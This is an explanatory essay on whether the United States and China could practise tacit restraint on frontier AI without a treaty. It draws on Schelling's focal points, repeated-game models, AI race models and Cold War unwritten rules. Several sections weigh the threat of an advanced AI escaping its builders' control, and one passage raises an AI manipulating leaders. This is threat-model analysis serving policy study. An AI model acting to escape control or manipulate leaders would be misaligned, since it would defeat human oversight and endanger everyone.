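# Tacit restraint between rival AI powers: could the United States and China hold back without a treaty?

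## What does it mean for rival powers to hold back without a treaty?

Tacit restraint means holding back from something one could do because one expects a rival to do the same, without a binding agreement. States have practised it even at war. Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other in battle in the Second World War. In the Korean War, the United States did not bomb bases in China, and its enemies did not bomb American bases in Japan. The American economist Thomas Schelling used both cases in *Arms and Influence* (1966) to show that enemies can keep to common limits while they fight. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts the book at length.

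Schelling thought the same process could work in peacetime. His 1960 essay, reprinted as *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), proposed counting as arms control anything that Washington and Moscow abstained from because each knew the other would probably abstain too. At the time, both had stopped testing nuclear weapons without a signed agreement or the right to inspect each other. In his view, the pause held partly because each side would probably resume testing if the other did. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961.

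The technology at issue between the United States and China is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models by feeding a program enormous amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Training and running a model both take compute, the processing power that comes mainly from specialised chips in large data centres. Since 2022, Washington has used export controls, government limits on selling goods or technology abroad, to restrict which AI chips and chipmaking machines China can buy.

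A treaty on advanced AI would be hard to write. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, broadly agree that traditional arms control suits the technology badly. Two of the contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explain that nuclear programmes have distinctive buildings and equipment that outsiders can observe, whereas civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets. That is a reason to consider informal restraint, but the same problem could weaken it, since a government that cannot inspect its rival's AI work may not be able to tell whether the rival is holding back.

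As of December 2026, the United States and China talk about AI risk, but they have no binding limit on developing AI and have not promised to slow down. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits and on a communication channel for incidents. The White House text uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI (elsewhere, superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability). The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese State Council's version uses "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both versions. Both texts commit the governments to communicate but do not limit what AI they can build.

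### From silence to ratified law

Arrangements between rivals differ in how much they put on paper and in what force the paper has.

| Form | What exists in writing | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unspoken limit | Nothing that binds the rivals to the limit | US and Soviet troops avoiding direct combat with each other; some of the early restraint on anti-satellite weapons |
| Reciprocal unilateral steps | Each government's own announcement | US and Soviet withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991; the Soviet test pause of 1985, which Washington did not match |
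| Political commitment | A stated promise without legal force | The 2015 US–China understanding on cyber theft |
| Signed but unratified treaty | A full text that never entered into force | SALT II, the 1979 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear forces |
| Ratified treaty | A text in force, usually with rules for checking compliance | The INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles; New START, until February 2026 |

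Many real cases fit more than one of these rows. Most of the states that refrained from using gas had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed it. Gallagher and Sankaran write in *Minimizing the Negative Effects of Advances in Military-Relevant Space Capabilities* that American officials dealt with anti-satellite weapons sometimes by signalling through conduct and sometimes by negotiating openly, and that the result was a mix of legal prohibitions and habit. An arrangement can also begin as law and continue as habit. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to stay under its ceilings for at least another year, and a contributor to Bidgood and Revill (2026), *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, judged in March that it still appeared to be doing so to some extent.

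Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva (2025), in *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*, credit ratified treaties with clear obligations, means of verification and a shared understanding of what counts as a breach. Treaties are also harder to leave, but they are much harder to conclude. Unilateral steps lack these advantages, but Bidgood and Revill point out that a government can take them quickly and fit them to its own forces, which helps when the two sides' arsenals differ. The rival may dismiss the gesture as propaganda, however. The two sides have usually agreed no way of checking, so each relies on its national technical means (its own satellites, signals interception and the like). A government can also reverse a unilateral policy on its own.

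Supporters of informal restraint have had different reasons. Researchers at Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control (1998) examined "reciprocal unilateral measures" because, as the Cold War ended, arms could be reduced faster than treaties could be negotiated. The Reagan administration turned to informal restraint because it was disappointed with treaties. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Arms Control With and Without Agreements* (1984) argued that any state can get an agreement by conceding enough, that an agreement is worth only what it changes, and that the United States should therefore add "arms control without agreements" to the traditional kind. The same paper accused the Soviet Union of violating agreements it had signed. If the worry is that a rival will cheat, a signed treaty adds little, but informal restraint is unlikely to make the rival more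 honest.

### Strangers in New York

Schelling (1980) used the idea of tacit bargaining to explain how two governments could arrive at the same limit without negotiating it. *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, defines tacit bargaining as bargaining "in which communication is incomplete or impossible". It matters where the parties cannot or will not negotiate, or where neither would trust the result. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, an article in *World Politics*, describes it as one government trying to shift another's choices through its behaviour, with little or no help from diplomatic exchange. The article treats this as a matter of degree, so rivals who also talk still bargain tacitly to the extent that they rely on actions.

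Schelling tried out the idea on what he called an unscientific sample of respondents. In one puzzle, each had to meet a stranger in New York City with no agreed meeting place and no way to communicate, knowing that the stranger faced the same problem. Neither can solve it just by predicting the other's choice, because that choice depends on a prediction about their own. Each needs a place so obvious that both will expect the other to think of it too. An absolute majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When also asked to name a time, nearly all chose noon.

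Schelling called such a place a focal point. In bargaining between rivals, a focal point is a limit so conspicuous that each side expects the other to settle on it. It may stand out for reasons that have little to do with its merits. Schelling suspected that Grand Central was the most common choice because his respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains arrive there.

Rivals, unlike strangers looking for each other, also disagree about where to meet. Schelling changed his puzzles to include this disagreement. Suppose A and B must each name heads or tails without talking. If both say heads, A gets $3 and B gets $2; if both say tails, A gets $2 and B gets $3; if they differ, neither gets anything. If they choose at random, they match half the time and each can expect $1.25. Let *p* be the probability B assigns to A saying heads. B can then expect 2*p* dollars from saying heads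 and 3(1 − *p*) from saying tails, so B should say heads whenever *p* is above 0.6. Once heads looks like the obvious answer, B does better to accept the smaller prize. In Schelling's trials, the disadvantaged player quite often accepted it.

A limit between rival powers can hold even if it favours one side, as long as both prefer it to no limit. Both players in the game have that preference by assumption, but a state that would rather press ahead whatever its rival does has no reason to look for the focal point. Schelling wrote that his analysis showed where to look for the terms of a tacit agreement but did not estimate how likely one was.

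People from New Haven also have much more culture in common than Washington and Beijing do. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) argued that such limits cross cultural boundaries remarkably well, and he gave an example from the Korean War. The unspoken rule was that Chinese bombing sorties originated in North Korea, so Chinese aircraft from Manchuria touched down at North Korean airstrips on the way to their American targets. This is good evidence that two hostile governments with little direct contact can recognize the same limit, although a border is an unusually easy limit to recognize.

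### Why "none" is easier than "some"

Gas was Schelling's main example of a limit that needs no negotiation. "No gas" has no variants, so neither side had to guess which version the other preferred. The warring governments could have settled on other rules, such as gas only against soldiers, gas only for the defending side, or no gas without warning, and some of these might have been fairer. But without negotiating, both governments would have had to pick the same rule from a long list.

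One of Schelling's map experiments shows the mechanism at small scale. Fifteen people had to choose a meeting point on a map with many crossroads and a single house. Eleven chose the house and met, while the other four each chose a different crossroads and met nobody. A crossroads is a sensible place to meet, but the map had too many for people to be likely to choose the same one.

A total ban is also easier to keep once it exists. Any use of gas clearly breaks it, whereas a partial ban leaves room for argument about quantities, targets and circumstances, which enemies who communicate through their actions would struggle to settle. Zero is also a natural place to stop. Schelling noted that a negotiator who retreats from demanding 60 per cent to demanding 50 can hold firm there, whereas one who retreats to 49 looks likely to keep conceding. He applied the same reasoning to the nuclear test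 pause. If each side had chosen for itself which explosive yields, altitudes and locations to give up, the two would probably not have chosen the same restrictions, or different ones that both considered equivalent.

Numerical limits therefore tend to need a written agreement, such as SALT II, which mainly capped missiles and bombers. A written agreement can also support an all-or-nothing rule. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling denied that the Geneva Protocol by itself explained why armies did not use gas. The protocol gave both sides a ready-made rule, which they kept because they feared gas attacks in return.

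An all-or-nothing limit is simple, but its burdens fall arbitrarily, and a party that dislikes it can try to weaken it. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, complained of a "taboo" on nuclear weapons and wanted it removed. Schelling warned that someone in that position may weaken a limit when little is at stake, so that it is gone when more is. He also thought unwritten conventions can be harder to destroy than written ones, because they exist in other people's minds, and Dulles did not succeed in removing the taboo. An all-or-nothing limit on AI faces a more basic difficulty. Neither government wants to do without AI, so any tacit limit would have to apply to some narrower act that both can recognise.

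### What only looks like restraint

A state may hold back for reasons unrelated to whether its rival does, and from outside this can look the same as tacit restraint.

Tacit restraint most closely resembles deterrence, but it requires both rivals to hold back. A deterred state holds back because its rival threatens to punish it, and the rival need not give up anything in return. For example, a state that does not invade a nuclear-armed neighbour is deterred even if the neighbour keeps arming. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* distinguishes the two by whether the parties can reach the outcome only through some joint, voluntary behaviour. Gas is a borderline case because the threat of reprisal plainly mattered, but a side that used gas stood to lose the other's restraint with the same weapon.

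Sometimes a state holds back from a weapon because it has no use for it. Gallagher and Sankaran report that by the early 1960s most senior American security officials had come to accept that delivering nuclear weapons from orbit would be "clumsy and ineffective". They therefore gave up little military advantage by keeping such weapons out of space, though they expected domestic pressure if the Soviets put bombs in orbit. Sometimes a state lacks the ability to build the weapon. Around the same time, a Pentagon review concluded that the Soviet Union was further from an effective anti-satellite weapon than Washington had feared. An observer could easily have mistaken such slow progress for a decision to hold back.

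Governments sometimes mistake a rival's unrelated pause for a response to their own restraint. In 1970 the Pentagon put its anti-satellite system on Johnston Island, in the Pacific, on standby for military and economic reasons, and some American officials hoped Moscow would see this as an invitation to reciprocate. When the Soviets stopped testing their own anti-satellite weapon in 1971, those officials believed the signal had worked. But a 1972 Soviet military appraisal still listed the Johnston Island system as active, and Gallagher and Sankaran conclude that the Soviet tests had apparently stopped for some other reason.

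A state's reason for holding back determines when it will stop doing so. Restraint ends when the rival stops reciprocating, and deterrence ends when the threat is no longer credible. Disinterest lasts until the weapon turns out to be useful, and inability lasts until the state acquires the means. A government that mistakes inability for restraint may hold back in return and gain nothing. This mistake is easy to make with AI because American export controls limit the compute that Chinese developers can buy, and a developer short of chips trains fewer large models whatever its government intends.

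## When is holding back rational, and does a race for a decisive lead change that?

Two governments can both prefer mutual restraint to a race and still end up racing. Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. For rival powers, cooperating means holding back and defecting means pressing ahead. These are the usual textbook payoffs, with A's first:

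| | B holds back | B presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A presses ahead | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are *R* = 3, the reward for mutual restraint; *P* = 1, the punishment for a mutual race; *T* = 5, the temptation to press ahead alone; and *S* = 0, the "sucker's payoff" for holding back alone. If B holds back, A gets 5 by pressing ahead and 3 by holding back. If B presses ahead, A gets 1 by pressing ahead and 0 by holding back. So A does better by pressing ahead whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both press ahead and get 1 each, though both would have got 3 if both had held back.

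Taking turns does not solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a version by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in which two farmers' corn ripens a day apart. The farmer who gets help first has no selfish reason to return it. The other farmer knows this and offers none, and both lose their harvests.

### What repetition changes

Rival powers choose repeatedly whether to hold back, so a government that presses ahead in one round may lose its rival's restraint in the next. How much that loss matters depends on δ (delta), the weight the government places on the next round compared with the current one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now. The weight is lower if leaders are impatient or doubt that there will be a next round.

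Suppose each government holds back until the other presses ahead, and from then on presses ahead for ever. Mutual restraint yields *R* in every round, worth *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). Cheating yields *T* once and *P* in every later round. Holding back is at least as good as cheating when

*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

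A government that values the next round at least half as much as this one therefore gains nothing by cheating on such a rival. This makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each government expects the other to press ahead, its best reply is still to do the same, and the race can continue indefinitely.

The result also depends on neither side knowing which round is the last. In a known last round, neither side risks losing the other's future restraint, so both press ahead. Both foresee this, so they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, players in long games with a fixed end act much as they do in games without one until the final few rounds. Even so, a government that expects the AI race to have a finish line, and thinks it knows roughly when, has a reason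 to cheat shortly before it.

### Slow responses and false alarms

The calculation so far assumes that the victim responds one round after the breach. The real detection lag, the time between one side's breach and the other side's response, may be longer. If the cheat enjoys *T* for *k* rounds before the rival responds, holding back is rational when

*R* ≥ (1 − δᵏ)*T* + δᵏ*P*, or δᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = 0.5.

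With *k* = 4, δ must be at least about 0.84, and with *k* = 12, at least about 0.94. However long the delay, a government tempted to cheat must give outcomes when retaliation begins at least half the weight it gives present ones. Patient governments can therefore tolerate slow detection, as long as a late response still hurts the cheat.

Permanent retaliation is also drastic, because one misunderstanding ends the restraint for good. Around 1980 the American political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for better strategies by running computer tournaments with the payoffs used here. Fourteen entrants submitted programs to the first, and each pair of programs played 200 rounds. The winner was tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and invited entries for a second tournament.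 He received 62, and tit for tat won again.

Tit for tat is the simplest form of reciprocity. It answers restraint with restraint and violation with violation. It can never outscore the opponent it is playing, but it won the tournaments because it drew many opponents into cooperating, while programs that exploited others did badly against each other. According to Player, in *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat*, thousands of works have since cited it as the best policy for encouraging cooperation. The tournaments could not show that, because the ranking depended on which programs entered and every program saw its opponent's moves perfectly.

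Governments sometimes misread each other's moves, and tit for tat handles such errors badly. Suppose two governments are following it, and A mistakes B's restraint for a breach and retaliates. In the next round, B copies the retaliation, while A returns to restraint because it has just seen B hold back. They then take turns punishing each other, and each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. Further errors can restore cooperation or produce a full race. If errors keep happening, even rarely, then in the long run the pair will spend a quarter of their time in each of the table's four cells and average 2.25.

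Generous tit for tat is a more forgiving variant that sometimes lets a breach pass. The mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund calculated in 1992 how forgiving it should be. With these payoffs, a player should overlook about one breach in three, since a more generous player invites exploitation. This forgiveness is tolerable because a player who holds back alone for a round scores only one point less than in a mutual race. If a single unanswered breach could be fatal, a government could not safely overlook any.

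In their *World Politics* article on tacit bargaining, George Downs and David Rocke studied arms races in which governments are unsure what a rival has done and what it wants. When a rival's arsenal seems to grow, the rival may have cheated, responded to something it misread, or wanted a larger arsenal all along. In the last case, the game may not be a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival prefers a race to mutual restraint, the game is what political scientists call deadlock, and no pattern of rewards and punishments will persuade the rival to hold back. A government that holds back first to learn what its rival wants risks giving such a rival a lead.

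### Temptation or fear

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state presses ahead even if it is sure that its rival will hold back. Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that many rivalries arise instead from a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. The others then arm too, and everyone may end up worse off, even if no state wants to dominate the rest.

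Jervis illustrated this with the stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a rabbit, but the others then go hungry. Every hunter would rather share the stag than eat a rabbit, so each will stay unless they fear that another will leave first.

Whether a state should move first depends heavily on whether it is in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a stag hunt played in turns is easy for rational players, because the second player sees the first hunt the stag and does the same. In Hume's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the first mover's generosity is wasted. A visible pause by the United States or China could therefore start mutual restraint if they are in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would help only as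 part of a longer game. Which game they are in depends on whether each government would rather have advanced AI alone or have neither side build it.

Jervis thought the security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and outsiders cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. States then have little time to wait and see, and no easy way to show they are harmless. AI may come close to this case because its civilian and military forms are so alike, and because many people in the American debate believe that whoever gets far enough ahead will win outright.

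### When one breach could end the game

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others and keep doing so. If a state could gain one by pressing ahead, the threat of retaliation deters it much less, because its rival may never be able to retaliate.

Suppose a breach has a probability *q* of ending the game with a prize worth *V* to the cheat. Otherwise the game continues as before, with one good round for the cheat and permanent retaliation afterwards. Holding back is rational only if

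*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 − *q*)[*T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ)] + *qV*.

With δ = 0.9, well above the 0.5 that the ordinary game required, mutual restraint is worth 3/0.1 = 30, and a breach that fails to be decisive is worth 5 + 9 = 14. If the prize is worth 100, the condition becomes 30 ≥ 14 + 86*q*, which fails once *q* exceeds about 0.19. If the prize is worth 1,000, that threshold drops below 0.02. A government patient enough to keep a limit in ordinary circumstances may therefore break it for a small chance of a decisive lead.

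However, the prize may be worthless if the AI escapes its builders' control. If there is a 50 per cent chance of that, the expected prize falls from 100 to 50, and the limit on *q* rises to about 0.44. At 70 per cent, the expected prize is 30, which is no more than restraint is worth, so a government gains nothing by a breach even if it is certain to be decisive. A government that doubts its ability to control very advanced AI therefore has a selfish reason to hold back, even if it thinks it could win.

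This toy model assumes that the rival holds back until provoked. Suppose instead that a government fears a 5 per cent chance in each round that its rival will win outright and leave it with nothing. The value of holding back falls from 30 to about 20.7. If pressing ahead would remove that danger, the limit on *q* drops from 0.19 to about 0.08, so fear can start a race that both governments would rather avoid. The model also omits war, third countries and the companies that do most of the AI development. It treats *q* as fixed, although a cheat's chances would depend on how far ahead it started and how quickly its rival responded. An AI that escaped control could also harm everyone, including the side that had held back, so the winner would lose more than it gained from the prize.

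### How a close race erodes safety

The danger that an AI escapes control may depend on how hard the rivals are racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Here *e* stands for enmity, and at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

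Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. With enmity *e*, beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because the two outcomes differ only if the AI works. The expected loss is the extra risk of disaster, ε, multiplied by the team's existing chance of winning, which is 1/*n* with *n* teams. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent.

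Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (*e* = 1), μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Full enmity, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity (*e* = 0.5), μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the model, the risk falls when skill matters more relative to cutting corners (a higher μ) and when there is less enmity between the teams. More surprisingly, the risk is always lowest when the teams' capabilities are unknown. When both are known, the stronger team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, which is very few if its rival is close behind.

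This complicates tacit restraint, which requires Washington and Beijing to watch each other. The more closely they watch, the better each will know how close the race is. But the information in the model is about capability, not whether a rival has kept to a limit. The teams also play only once, so they cannot reward each other for being careful. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. The model is a reason to look for ways to show compliance that reveal little else, but it does not show that governments would be safer knowing nothing.

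### Could winning be as bad as losing?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing by accepting two assumptions from the case for it: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. They argue that a state which believed this should expect three dangers from a race.

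A race for a decisive lead could start a war. An AI that could disable a rival's nuclear forces would threaten the rival's survival, so the rival would have reason to attack the project before it finished. The rival might hold back if it did not understand the stakes, but then nobody would have a reason to race it. It might also hold back if the project stayed secret, but a project of this size would be hard to hide. Finally, it might hold back if it expected to win the race itself, but then it must be close behind, which leaves the leader no spare time for safety.

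Another danger is that the leader loses control of its AI, which would have to overpower other countries' armed forces and whatever advanced AI they had by then. Katzke and Futerman reason that this probably requires extremely fast improvement, which leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. The last danger is that a system able to defeat foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it enormous power over their own country, so an American victory might not preserve American democracy.

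If these dangers are serious enough, both governments prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and the game is a stag hunt (Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma). In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. This is why they think monitoring could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

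That figure depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone is worth 9 and a mutual race 5, the game is still a stag hunt, but a government needs to be 83 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself makes sense. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a state that would race despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that, if it abstains, China will build one, ending in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will accept the 10 per cent risk to avoid the 20 per cent one. It would hold back only if it came to believe that the chance of China going ahead was below 10 per cent.

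The argument is persuasive to anyone who holds both of its starting assumptions and takes loss of control seriously. It is less persuasive to a government that is confident it can control its AI, or one that wants dominance for its own sake. Such a government would most like to race while its rival holds back, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma again.

Role-playing exercises give weak support to the fear of war. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players act for governments and AI companies. The facilitators recalled that races often split the players into national blocs, and that the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. These recollections show that players who believe the stakes are total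 readily think of using force, but they are not evidence of what real presidents would do.

### A pause that gets harder to keep

Even two governments that want a pause need time to respond if one of them cheats. In an ordinary repeated game, a late response can still deter cheating, but it is useless if the cheater has already gained a decisive lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how the time available to respond shrinks during a pause.

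In Gan's main example, one country is six months ahead of the other when both stop improving their most capable AI. If the follower secretly resumed immediately, it would need 12 months to catch up. That is longer than the original lead because about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding compute during the pause, with the total doubling every six months, so a follower that waited before cheating would have more chips. It could catch up in 8.6 months after a year of compliance and in 5.7 months after two years, although the visible gap between the two countries would not have changed.

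Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter a secret advance. Successful cheating is worth 3.2 to a country, mutual compliance 2.5 and an open race 1.0. A cheat caught in time gets only 1.0, because its rival resumes development. Cheating is no better than complying once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 per cent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. With 12 months to catch a cheat, fairly modest monitoring is enough. As that window shrinks, more monitoring is needed per month, and each country will spend at most the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At Gan's assumed cost of monitoring, the window must be at least 6.9 months. It falls below that after 18.9 months, and monitoring then costs more than the pause is worth.

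The date moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month at which both sides still gain from the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| The leader takes two months to resume development | 10.9 |
| Both countries match their safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worth starting |

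Closely matched rivals have less time because the follower relies on its own research, which speeds up as compute grows. With as much compute as the leader, a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. But if an open race would be unequal, with the leader expecting 55 per cent of the control instead of half, the follower gains less from the pause and has more reason to cheat, which moves the date forward to month 10.8.

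Gan models a negotiated pause, with monitoring that both sides accept and pay for. Tacit restraint has no inspectors, so monitoring would probably cost more or work less well, and in the model either change shortens the pause or prevents it. But time runs out on the pause only because compute keeps growing, so a limit that also slowed that growth would let the pause last longer.

The example also assumes that catching up with a paused leader is decisive, which may not be true. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader during a 36-month pause, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after it resumes. The payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative rather than estimated, so the dates are not forecasts. The more reliable result is that two countries can appear to stand still while the time left to respond to a breach gets shorter.

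Gan's model also shows that the danger of a race, which gives both governments a reason to hold back, can weaken the threat that deters cheating. That threat is to restart the race. If racing is dangerous enough, a country that discovers cheating may prefer to stay paused, and its rival can foresee this. When Gan replaces the example's mild risks with those from the simulation, in which racing leads to catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, the threat to restart is not credible for the first 6.1 months. It becomes credible only after safety research during the pause has made a race more survivable.

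### Is a decisive lead possible, and does it matter?

All of this depends on whether a lead in AI could be decisive. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts it. He argues that nuclear weapons let a weak state destroy a strong state's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it very dangerous to invade. To overcome such a defence, a country with superior AI would need either to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons in a single strike or to block nearly all of them after launch.

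Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse together, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could also add decoys or cut its command systems off from outside networks. If one side built a near-perfect missile shield, the other would have reason to deliver bombs by other means, such as smuggling them into cities. Turning a brilliant weapon design into usable force also takes factories, training and countless decisions by organisations.

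Even without nuclear weapons, a lead might not last. Katzke and Futerman concede that if AI improves gradually, rivals can copy the advances, keep pace through their own projects or interfere before anyone gets far ahead. In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so there was no single winner.

If the doubters are right, *q* or *V* is much smaller than supporters of a race suppose, and the United States and China are closer to the ordinary repeated game, in which a country that is cheated can still respond. Fearon makes a strong case that superior AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another, but a weaker case that it would not bring more limited gains. He accepts that better targeting could help China seize Taiwan, and that it could matter greatly for a time if only one side could disable the other's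 military networks. He also admits he has no answer to an AI that could manipulate a country's leaders at will, though he considers that fanciful.

However, a race can start even if the doubters are right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. A government that wrongly fears a disarming strike may still attack a rival's AI projects to prevent one. In the toy model too, *q* and *V* are the decision-maker's estimates. Two governments that privately doubt a decisive lead can still start a race if each thinks the other believes in one, because each then has reason to expect a breach.

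The belief has influential supporters in the United States. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that Congress, which it advises, fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks. They also quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might instead be content to let American companies develop such AI first, then copy the results and try to put them to better use. If so, China would have less reason to fear an American lead, but it would not be practising restraint, since its plan would depend on the Americans pressing ahead.

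The belief that a rival could gain a decisive lead is less dangerous if the loser expects to survive. The facilitators of the game *Intelligence Rising* came to think that good outcomes often require rival states to guarantee each other's autonomy before transformative AI arrives. The value of such a guarantee depends on whether the side that is behind believes it would survive the other's victory. But according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, players found trust hard to establish even when they had agreed to slow down, and they often deceived each other.

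## Which unwritten rules did the United States and the Soviet Union keep?

The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for more than forty years but never openly fought each other. In *The Long Peace* (1986), the American historian John Lewis Gaddis partly credited rules that neither government had negotiated or written down. He listed five, and each has at least one example from the Cold War.

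| Rule | A case |
|---|---|
| Respect spheres of influence | In 1956 Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary. Washington had encouraged the rebels but did not intervene. |
| Avoid direct military confrontation | In 1948 Stalin blockaded the western half of Berlin. The Western powers flew in supplies instead of forcing the roads open, and Soviet forces did not shoot down the planes. |
| Use nuclear weapons only as a last resort | The United States lost the war in Vietnam without using them. |
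| Prefer predictable anomaly to unpredictable rationality | West Berlin remained a Western enclave inside East Germany until 1990. |
| Do not undermine the other side's leadership | Soviet leaders did not try to exploit the Watergate scandal, which brought down President Nixon. |

West Berlin was a "predictable anomaly" because an enclave deep in hostile territory made little sense, but each side knew what to expect from it. Trying to remove the anomaly could have started a war. Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, began a three-year crisis by issuing an ultimatum over Berlin, whereas his own successor, Leonid Brezhnev, negotiated an agreement on the city in 1971. Khrushchev's biographer William Taubman drew this contrast in *What Kept the Cold War "Cold"?*, a 2014 Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion.

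The rule about leadership has the weakest support. Graham Allison, a political scientist on the same panel, described a declassified American strategy that combined deterrence and negotiation with "undermining". Washington may have avoided exploiting a Soviet leader's troubles, but it did try to weaken the Soviet system.

### How a rule forms without a meeting

*International Order and Spheres of Influence* (Keal, 1983), a chapter of *Unspoken Rules and Superpower Dominance*, treats the superpowers' spheres as tacit understandings, which observers have to infer from what each power did and what it let the other do. When one power sends troops into a neighbouring country, the other condemns this but keeps its own forces away. After a few such episodes, both governments expect the same response next time. Washington stayed out of East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.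 Moscow sent no troops when the United States helped overthrow Guatemala's government in 1954 or when American forces landed in the Dominican Republic in 1965.

A paper reposted by The Republic of Agora (2023) describes the United States and the Soviet Union as acknowledging each other's vital interests "slowly, grudgingly". Etzioni (2015) argues in *Spheres of Influence* that spheres of influence can help to avoid war because they are tacit agreements. In a similar way, the two governments came to tolerate each other's spy satellites and, for a time, paused their nuclear tests.

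Eisenhower might have stayed out of Hungary even if there had been no unwritten rule. American troops could not have reached the country without crossing neutral territory or a Soviet ally, and they would then have had to fight the Soviet army. Korea is stronger evidence of such a rule, because there a government caught its rival breaking a limit, could have exposed the breach, and chose to help preserve the limit instead.

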